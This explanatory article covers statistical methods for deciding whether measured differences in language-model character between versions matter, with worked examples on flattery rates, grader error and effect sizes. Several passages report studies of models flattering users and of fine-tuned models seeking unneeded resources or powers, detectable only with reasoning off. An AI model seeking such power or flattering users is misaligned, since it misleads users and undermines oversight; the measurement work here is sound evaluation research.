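# Deciding when a measured difference in model character matters

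## What is compared when two model versions are said to differ in character

A language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to a user. Its character is the set of stable tendencies in how it behaves, such as how readily it flatters or how candid, warm or cautious it is. Character is distinct from capability, which is what the model can do. Two models may be equally good at solving equations even though only one of them praises every question.

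AI companies replace their models often, and a new release tends to behave a little differently from the last. Sometimes the difference is obvious, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. More often it appears only in measurement, as a slight rise in a small percentage. The company then has to decide whether to release the new version anyway. That decision depends partly on statistics and partly on how the behavior affects people.

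### Character and version

Researchers define character differently. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) includes any characteristic that sets a model's responses apart from those of other models and that people do not usually regard as a capability. Examples are bold type, long answers, confidence and compliments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) covers more serious traits, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, accepts being shut down, and passes up chances to expand its own access. It calls these stable tendencies "dispositions". Both kinds of trait are part of character in the broad sense, and both can be seen only over many replies, so one flattering answer does not show that a model tends to flatter.

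Companies shape their models' character on purpose, so a measured shift may be what the developer wanted. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes "character training" as a late stage of training in which leading developers cultivate traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness in their assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. A shift is a regression when a behavior the developer tracks gets worse from one version to the next.

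A model's behavior depends on how it is run as well as on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan therefore compares what he calls "arms", each consisting of a model plus everything about how it runs, including the temperature (a setting for how much randomness enters the choice of words) and whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. In one experiment, he trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, three-quarters of them with subtly harmful answers, and then tested whether it would decline resources and powers that its task did not need. With reasoning switched on, it declined about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model declined 30 percentage points less often than the copy. Because Kaplan deliberately induced this change in a small model, the 30-point figure can't be used to estimate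 the effect in commercial systems. But the result is reason enough to treat the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two versions.

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, tested one model twice under the same name in the developer's API, two months apart, and the results differed sharply.

Versions come to differ for several reasons, including new training data and adjusted reward signals, the scores that make some outputs more likely during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change caused by a reward signal. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI had been rewarding a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward favored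 answers with creature words over answers to the same task without them. The creature words then spread to replies outside the Nerdy setting. They also appeared in GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three such changes to its coding product in the spring of 2026: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that capped the length of answers. Users complained that the product had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Those complaints were mostly about capability, but a new default or instruction can change character too.

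So much changes between two releases that comparing them seldom shows what caused a difference. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, after training meant to reduce that flattery. Anthropic declined to attribute the drop to the training because many other things had changed between the two generations.

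### How a trait rate comes about

Most comparisons of character use a trait rate, the share of a model's responses or conversations that show a given behavior. To measure it, researchers give the model a set of prompts, and a grader labels whether each answer shows the behavior. The grader is usually another language model but may be a person.

Kaplan's test of self-interest illustrates the choices in this procedure. He began with 30 questions and had a model write six paraphrases of each, for a total of 180 prompts. A second language model classified each reply as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. Only declining counted as aligned, meaning the behavior a developer would want. If Kaplan had also counted hedging as aligned, every model's score would have stayed the same or risen without any change in the replies.

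*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the work. Given a description of a behavior, one AI agent invents scenarios that might elicit it, and another plays the user (and any software the model calls on) while the model under test responds. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and the trait rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The best judge model was fairly trustworthy. On 40 transcripts that the researchers also labeled by hand, its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the results depended heavily on which model played the user. For one planted quirk, the altered model and the normal one scored about 6 points apart with three of the models in that role, and about 1 point apart with the fourth.

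A trait rate depends on both the model and the test, so two versions are comparable when they have been tested with the same prompts, grader and cut-off. Kaplan argues that the grader need not be perfect under those conditions, because its biases affect both versions alike and cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The exception is a change that the grader cannot detect at all.

The unit of counting has to match too. In Anthropic's guidance study, an automatic grader found flattery in 9% of conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* counts behaviors per turn, and in its test conversations ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. These two figures can't show that one company's model flatters ten times as much as the other's.

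Some tests compare responses directly instead of measuring a rate. Findeis and colleagues show a grader two responses to the same prompt and ask which has more of a trait. They convert the verdicts into a "strength" score from −1 to 1, which measures how much more often than chance the grader picks one model's responses. They applied the method to two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the public release and an experimental one that ran on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. The experimental version scored 0.95 for a more enthusiastic tone, meaning that the grader judged it the more enthusiastic of the two almost every time. A faint but consistent difference in tone would score as high as an obvious one, so the method is good at finding differences but doesn't measure their size well.

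### Points, percentages and margins of error

In an invented example, a company tests two versions of a chatbot for flattery, with 4,000 conversations for each. A grader marks 160 of version A's conversations as flattering and 200 of version B's.

| Invented example | Version A | Version B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | 4,000 | 4,000 | |
| Flattering conversations | 160 | 200 | 40 |
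| Trait rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 point |
| Standard error | 0.31 points | 0.34 points | 0.46 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.4% to 4.6% | 4.3% to 5.7% | 0.1 to 1.9 points |

A rise from 4% to 5% is an increase of 1 percentage point, or 25% in relative terms. Both descriptions are correct, and they leave very different impressions. A rise from 40% to 41% is also 1 point, but only 2.5% in relative terms.

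Relative changes tend to be largest when the behavior is rare. Kaplan asks what to make of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, an increase of half a percentage point, or 125%. OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the prevalence did not look "especially alarming" at the time because the word had been so uncommon before. A percentage change can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic reports "a 3% drop" on one evaluation after the change to its system prompt, a reader cannot tell whether the score fell by 3 percentage points or by 3% of its former value. Giving both rates, as in "from 4.0% to 5.0%", removes the ambiguity.

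The lower rows of the table concern chance. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the 4,000 prompts are only a sample of those the company might have used, so a second test of version A would probably not produce exactly 160 flattering conversations.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If a flattering conversation scores 1 and any other scores 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate of flattering conversations. For version A, it is about 0.20. Testing more conversations does not make it smaller, because it describes how much the conversations vary.

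The standard error describes the measured rate: how far it would typically stray from the true one if the company repeated the test with fresh conversations. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language models. For a yes-or-no behavior,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and for the gap between two separately tested versions,

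SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

With A's and B's numbers the second formula gives 0.46 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured value. For the gap, that is 1.0 ± 0.9 points, or about 0.1 to 1.9. If the company ran the whole comparison many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. The interval for the gap is the right one for judging whether A and B differ, and it lies entirely above zero, even though the separate intervals for A and B overlap a little.

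These calculations assume that the conversations are independent and account only for sampling error. If the grader mistakes ordinary politeness for flattery, both rates are too high, and the interval does not reflect that error.

### Real, large, important

Suppose a colleague reports that model B is "significantly" more flattering than model A. The report does not distinguish between three questions that the statistician Roger Kirk separated: whether an effect is real or due to chance, how large it is if real, and whether it is large enough to be useful. In *Practical Significance*, Kirk calls the first "statistical significance" and the third "practical significance". *Beyond small, medium, or large*, by Bakker, Cai and colleagues, presents the same three questions to education researchers. For an unwelcome change in a model, the third question becomes whether the difference is large enough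 to change a decision.

For A and B, the answer to the first question is narrowly yes by the usual standard. If the two versions had the same true rate, a gap of 1 point or more in either direction would turn up in about 3% of such tests. That probability is called the p-value, and many fields conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

The second question is about effect size, which is how large the difference is. Here it is 1 percentage point, or 10 more flattering conversations in every 1,000, with an interval from 1 more to 19 more. Psychologists often restate such differences on a unit-free scale and apply Jacob Cohen's labels "small", "medium" and "large", but these labels don't measure the consequences of a difference either.

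Statistical significance is a poor measure of how large a difference is because it depends heavily on the amount of testing. If the company had run 400,000 conversations per version, rates of 4.0% and 4.1% would have been significantly different, even though the gap is one-tenth as large. In Miller's example of two fictional models, a gap of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems is significant, but a larger gap of 3.1 points on 164 programming problems is not. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, warns that even a minute difference will be significant with enough data, and advises against basing business or policy decisions on a p-value threshold alone.

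The company cannot answer the third question from its data alone. If the chatbot helps programmers and "flattering" mostly means opening with "Great question!", ten more such openings per 1,000 conversations would hardly delay a version that also fixes more bugs. But if people ask the chatbot for advice about their marriages, and "flattering" means agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side (an example from Anthropic's guidance study), the company might well hold version B back, even though the rates, the interval and the p-value are the same.

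*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change in a measured behavior that exceeds a threshold, which depends on the metric and the application. In its example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot tell users to seek immediate help in 85%, 90% and 20% of urgent cases. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the 5-point rise is not a behavioral shift, but the 70-point drop is.

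By that threshold, the difference between A and B does not matter. A company that set its limit at half a point would conclude that it does, since the measured gap is 1 point, but the evidence for that conclusion would be weak. The definition compares the limit with the measured change, and the true gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The company can be fairly confident that B flatters more than A, but it would need more conversations to know whether the true gap exceeds half a point.

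## Telling a real difference from measurement noise

Two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. The company can therefore learn little from a difference between versions until it knows how much results vary when the same model is retested.

The interval for versions A and B, 0.1 to 1.9 points, covers only sampling error, not variation from the grader, the servers or the training run. Miller brought such error bars, which had long been routine in other experimental sciences, into a field that mostly compared scores without them. Later work deals largely with what the simple formula leaves out.

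### Prompts and answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the chance in the choice of prompts data noise and the chance in the model's answers prediction noise. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance between answers to the same prompt.

Wang illustrates data noise with two models whose answers have no randomness. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. A different set of 100 questions would typically change either score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better.

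Asking each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

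Rerunning a fixed set of prompts and measuring the scatter understates the uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that several benchmarks compute their intervals this way. For one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

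Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness. The model may behave differently at that setting, and reducing the variance among answers to the same question may increase the variance between questions. In his true-or-false example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and the variance between questions triples.

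### The same prompts for both versions

Some prompts invite flattery from almost any model, and a test set with many of them raises every version's rate. If both versions answer the same prompts, the company can subtract one label from the other prompt by prompt, and this shared part drops out. The variance of the difference on a prompt is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two versions tend to flatter on the same prompts. With separate prompts the last term is zero.

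Suppose A and B had answered the same 4,000 prompts, and both versions flattered the user on 100 of them, only A on another 60, and only B on another 100. The rates are still 4% and 5%, but the standard error of the gap falls from 0.46 to 0.32 points, and the 95% interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. With separate prompts, the company would have needed more than twice as many conversations to get that precision.

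Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. The invented example fits this rule well, with a standard error of 0.32 points for the gap and 0.31 for version A's score. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it is unclear how well the rule works for traits such as flattery.

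Pairing works best when combined with averaging. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models tested separately must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the noise from the problems, and averaging then removes much of what is left.

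When a company compares several candidates with one old version, it should sample the old version more than once per prompt. Kaplan did this in an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. In a pilot with one reference answer from the old version per prompt, an unusually weak reference answer made every candidate look better, and about half the variance in a candidate's score was common to all candidates. With two reference answers, that proportion fell to 12%.

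### Counting questions instead of paraphrases

Test sets often contain families of similar prompts. If a model always gave the same answer to all six paraphrases of a question, 180 prompts would hold no more information than 30. Real answers agree only partly, so the effective number lies somewhere in between. The clustered standard error takes this into account:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ci − d̄) )² ).

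Here d_ci is the difference between the two versions on paraphrase i of question c, d̄ is the average difference, and n is the number of prompts. The formula adds up the deviations within each question before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make the error larger and those in opposite directions cancel out.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error grew by 10%. Wang's analysis omits this correction, so his figures are too optimistic for test sets built from paraphrases.

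Kaplan gets the same protection by resampling. He draws 30 questions at random from his 30, allowing repeats and keeping each question's paraphrases together, and recalculates the gap. He repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, some of his comparisons had up to three times the variance that independent prompts would give, and intervals up to about 1.7 times as wide. He points out that a well-known test of broad misalignment has only eight questions, so researchers who use it have eight independent observations however many replies they collect.

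### What the grader adds

Kaplan's argument that a grader's biases cancel between versions is only partly right. A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly flattering responses that it labels as flattering, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the grader will on average report

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

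*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. For two versions with true flattery rates of 4% and 5%, such a grader would report 32.4% and 33.0%. The inflated level disappears in the subtraction, but the gap has shrunk from 1 point to 0.6. In general, if the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by

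J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

If researchers know the error rates from a human-labeled sample, they can estimate the true rate as (p + specificity − 1)/J, where p is the measured rate and J is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Grader errors distort the comparison more when they differ between the versions. Suppose version B has a warmer tone, and the grader wrongly flags 31% of its non-flattering responses instead of 30%. B's reported rate rises by almost one percentage point, about as much as the true difference between the versions. When a behavior is rare, the grader could wrongly flag nearly all responses, so even a slight change in its false alarm rate can outweigh the true difference.

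*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison that such errors reversed. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals far from zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. A correction that assumed equal error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. A method that used labeled answers from each model separately put Gemma ahead, but made its lead about three times too large.

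Fiedler studied correctness rather than character, and two successive versions from one company probably resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do. Still, if a new version has a different tone, the grader's error rates may not be equal for both versions. Fiedler recommends checking the grader against labeled answers from each model and reporting J for both, along with the difference.

The choice of grader also adds error. Messing had three graders score responses from four commercial models on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders, including those specific to particular items or prompt wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Standard errors that left out such differences were 53% to 70% too small in this test and in one on political ideology.

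More data makes confidence intervals less reliable when a single grader and prompt wording produce all the scores. In tests simulated by Messing, one language model with one prompt wording graded pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one grader's scores. On the safety benchmark, using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

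Kaplan's classifier accounts for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. This seems to be the opposite result, but Kaplan measured how consistent one classifier is with itself. He had it label the same 600 replies twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. If a grader is always too strict, that strictness adds nothing to Kaplan's figure but a good deal to Messing's. Constant strictness affects the level of a score much more than the gap between versions, so Kaplan's figure is closer to what a company comparing versions needs. Neither figure includes the error that arises when a grader is stricter with one version than with the other.

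### Training runs and servers

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model five times on the same harmless instructions, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, one copy fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. Part of that spread comes from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single copy also varied.

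Some behaviors depend on the seed more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a larger model learning to reason in Greek. Two averaged about 76 across the tests and the third averaged 68.7, a bigger difference than any change to the training data or method had produced. But all three runs reasoned in Greek every time. Kaplan repeated three of his training runs with a second seed, and the results agreed within their margins of error.

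A company deciding whether to release version B can ignore variation between training seeds, because users will interact with this particular model. To find out whether new training data made B flatter users more, the company has to repeat the training with different seeds, both with and without the new data, because one run of each can't separate the effect of the data from chance.

Identical weights can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes prompts from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.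 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in models that reason before answering, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Server faults can also cause a real drop in the quality of a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem at first looked like normal variation. Running both versions on the same server keeps differences between servers out of the comparison, but it won't reveal a fault on the other servers that users reach.

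### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan combined several of these precautions and also checked the measurement itself. He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three sets of questions. The first is the self-interest test, which has 30 questions ("stems"), each paraphrased six ways. The second, built the same way, tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases.

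His null test compares a model with itself. Every arm answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. On self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 arms, matching the expected 5% error rate. This happened for one arm on one of the other two question sets and for none on the other. The intervals are therefore about the right width for the noise in the answers. The test can't check whether the grader treats two different versions alike, because both samples come from the same model.

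Kaplan also checked that the instrument responds to changes of known strength. The copy of Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful medical answers belonged to a series in which the harmful share ranged from 1% to 100%. He repeated some of these proportions on Llama. His baseline was a copy trained only on correct answers, because training can change behavior whatever its content. Training Llama only on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

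From the standard error he calculated the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

A measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that large, the test would miss it half the time. If the true gap were 2.8 standard errors, the test would miss it 20% of the time. For versions A and B, 2.8 standard errors is 1.3 points with separate prompts and 0.9 with shared ones, so the original test was too small to detect a true gap of 1 point reliably.

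With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, and Kaplan could detect a change as small as about 3 points. Qwen with reasoning off (about 85% aligned) and Llama (about 63%) gave more varied answers, and the smallest detectable change rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many stems, or 120 instead of 30. A better classifier would help little, since most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers.

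Scores near the top of the scale are precise, but they leave less room for differences between models to show. Reasoning had this effect on Qwen by making every copy more aligned, including those trained on harmful advice. The table shows how the aligned rate on self-interest differs from that of the copy trained on correct advice, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
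|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (has no reasoning phase) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The 75% copy's 30-point change appeared only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it shifted by 1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), so someone who ran only this test would conclude that the model had resisted the harmful training. Readings of the model's internal activity matched the reasoning-off result. On the measure closest to self-interest, the 75% copy had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful copy.

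A null result therefore holds only for the settings tested, and asking more questions with reasoning on would not have revealed the change. In a separate experiment, the 75% copy drifted by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points when reasoning was capped at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A customer who shortens or disables reasoning to save money may be using a setting that nobody has tested.

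Null results also differ in how much they rule out. The 4.7-point drop at the 25% dose with reasoning off was not significant, but its 90% interval reached down to −9.2. For the 75% copy with reasoning on, the 90% interval stayed within 3 points of the baseline. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a set limit. With a limit of 5 points, the second result would count as "no change" and the first would remain undecided.

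Kaplan's limits apply to his questions and his two models, and he induced the changes instead of studying a company's updates. He also ran the reasoning-on doses and their baseline on different servers, so shifts of up to 3 points in that row may be server noise.

### Testing many traits at once

A company rarely tests only one trait. If it tests 40 traits at the 5% level and none has changed, it will get two false alarms on average, the same number as in Kaplan's null test on self-interest. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Comparing more versions also adds tests, since six versions make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis accounts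 for the number of comparisons and the fact that every model answered the same questions.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 traits, a result needs a p-value below 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%, but the minimum detectable difference rises from 2.8 to about 4.1 standard errors, so the company will miss more real changes.

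The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.125%, the second with 0.25%, and so on up to 5% for the fortieth. The company reports the last trait that passes and every trait ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported changes will be false.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to differences nobody had thought of in advance. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and describes how the two models under test seem to differ. Another then scores fresh responses against that description without being told which model wrote them. Fresh responses are essential because the ones that suggested a difference will nearly always seem to confirm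 it. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a copy retrained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed on one set of prompts. After a narrower change, about 41 of 135 did.

A company looking for regressions can use a lenient threshold for its first screen if it retests every flagged trait on new prompts. An unchanged trait flagged by mistake has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant change in the same direction on the retest.

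Combining all traits into one score avoids multiple testing, but it can hide a real change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behavior. The overall score of the fully harmful copy fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, but self-interest alone fell by about 18. Because he had chosen that dimension for its large shift, he wrote new questions and tested it again. The second test showed a drop of 12 points, which is a fairer estimate because when one trait stands out among many, part of its measured shift is usually due to chance.

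## Effect-size conventions from psychology, applied to models

A rise in flattery from 4% to 5% of conversations is easy to picture, but many traits have no such natural unit. If a grader scores warmth from 1 to 10, few people could say whether a rise of 0.3 is a lot. Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaire scores, so they often divide the difference by a measure of spread. They then classify the result, a unitless standardized effect size, as "small", "medium" or "large". Researchers who study language models have adopted both the formulas and the labels.

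### d, r and h

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean_B − mean_A) / s.

When both versions have the same number of conversations, s = √((s_A² + s_B²)/2), where s_A and s_B are the two standard deviations. If version A averages 6.0 for warmth, version B averages 6.3, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

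The correlation r measures how well one variable predicts another, on a scale from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

To compare two versions, A and B, let x be 0 for a conversation with A and 1 for a conversation with B, and let y be the trait score. With the same number of conversations for each version, the correlation between x and y is r = d/√(d² + 4), which is about half of d when d is small.

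Cohen's h compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p_B − 2 arcsin √p_A.

h uses an arcsine transformation because the spread of a yes-or-no behavior depends on its rate. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%. After the transformation, the sampling error for a given sample size is nearly the same at every rate. The standard error of h is therefore √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), the formula given in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal states.

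The invented chatbot's flattery rate rises from 4% to 5%, which gives a d and an h of about 0.05 and an r of about 0.02. With 4,000 conversations per version, the 95% interval for h runs from roughly 0.005 to 0.09.

### Cohen's cut-offs and their rivals

Jacob Cohen proposed cut-offs for all three measures, and later authors proposed others for r.

| Convention | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
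| Cohen, for d and h | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cohen, for r | .10 | .30 | .50 |
| Gignac and Szodorai, for r | .10 | .20 | .30 |
| Funder and Ozer, for r | .10 | .20 | .30 |

The difference between A and B is far below Cohen's cut-off for a "small" effect (h = 0.2), even at the top of its interval. B would have to flatter in 8.8% of conversations, more than twice as often as A, to reach that cut-off, and in 19% to reach "medium".

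According to Funder and Ozer's *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), Cohen offered these labels reluctantly, for planning studies when researchers had no better basis, and later told friends that he regretted suggesting them. He compared a small effect to the difference in average height between teenage girls a year apart in age, and described a medium one as visible to the naked eye.

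Cohen's labels are not consistent across measures. A "medium" d of 0.5 converts to an r of .24, which is below his "medium" for r. Some papers keep his thresholds but change the labels. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compares physics students in the United States and South Africa, calls an h between 0.2 and 0.5 "moderate" and an h of 0.5 or more "high". *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses Cohen's labels to compare how often models from different companies and generations cooperate.

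In 2016, Gignac and Szodorai collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. The average was .19, with a quarter below .11 and a quarter above .29. Based on these results, they proposed calling a correlation of .10 small, .20 typical and .30 relatively large.

Funder and Ozer use the same three numbers and add one at each end. They call an r of .05 "very small" for a single event but say it may have consequences before long if the event recurs. They take this argument from Robert Abelson's analysis of baseball batting. They call an r of .40 or more "very large" and, in psychology, probably a gross overestimate. They offer the scale "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", and only for effects that researchers have estimated reliably. For an r of .05, the 95% interval excludes zero only with a sample of about 1,500 people or more.

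On this scale too, the difference between A and B is less than "very small". The warning about very large effects makes less sense for models than for people. Human behavior has many causes, so any one of them is unlikely to explain much of it. But a single line in the system prompt telling a model to end every reply with a question may produce an r close to 1 without any measurement error.

### Why squaring r misleads

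Researchers often square r and call the result the share of variance "explained". For A and B that share is 0.06%, which sounds negligible. Psychologists have used this calculation to belittle one another's findings. In 1968, for example, Walter Mischel argued that personality traits correlate with behavior at .30 at most, and so account for less than 10% of the variance.

Funder and Ozer object that squaring a correlation changes the unit of measurement. They use an example from Richard Darlington in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime, winning 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. The dime matters twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff is twice as high (.89 against .45). But the squared correlations are 80% and 20%, which makes the dime seem four times as important. Funder and Ozer allow that r² may be useful for judging how well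 a statistical model fits, but they consider it misleading as a measure of effect size.

The same distortion would affect a comparison of regressions. If one candidate version raised flattery by 1 point and another raised it by 2 points from the same starting rate, the second version's r would be about twice as large and its r² about four times as large.

### The binomial display and the aspirin example

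Rosenthal and Rubin introduced the binomial effect size display in 1982 to show what a correlation means in outcomes. It imagines 200 patients, of whom 100 receive a treatment and 100 do not, and assumes that half of the 200 recover. The number of recoveries among the treated is then

50 + 100r/2,

and the other numbers follow by subtraction. With an r of .30, 65 of the treated patients recover and 35 of the untreated. Someone who had squared the correlation to 9% would hardly expect a gap that wide.

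Aspirin is the standard example of a tiny correlation with serious consequences. According to Funder and Ozer, Rosenthal calculated that an r of .03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack meant 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people. An r of .03 is below the threshold for "small" in every convention in the table.

The display overstates differences in rare outcomes because it assumes that half of all people have the outcome. In the heart attack example, it would show an r of .03 as 51.5 good outcomes against 48.5, a gap of 3 in 100, but the actual gap is 85 in 10,845, which is less than 1 in 100. It would also turn the flattery example's 5% against 4% into 51.2% against 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 1.

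A trait rate doesn't need this display because it is already a share of conversations. The display is more useful for something like a warmth score, which has no outcome to count. When a unit is meaningful in itself, Funder and Ozer recommend plain counts. They cite a "fact box" on antibiotics for acute bronchitis, in which 51 of 100 untreated patients still have a cough after 14 days and 19 feel ill in other ways, such as nausea. With antibiotics, those counts are 32 and 23. A company could compare two versions of a model in the same format, with flattering conversations per 1,000 in one row and failed tasks per 1,000 in the next, so that decision-makers can see what they would gain and lose.

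### A large change in formatting and a small one in harm

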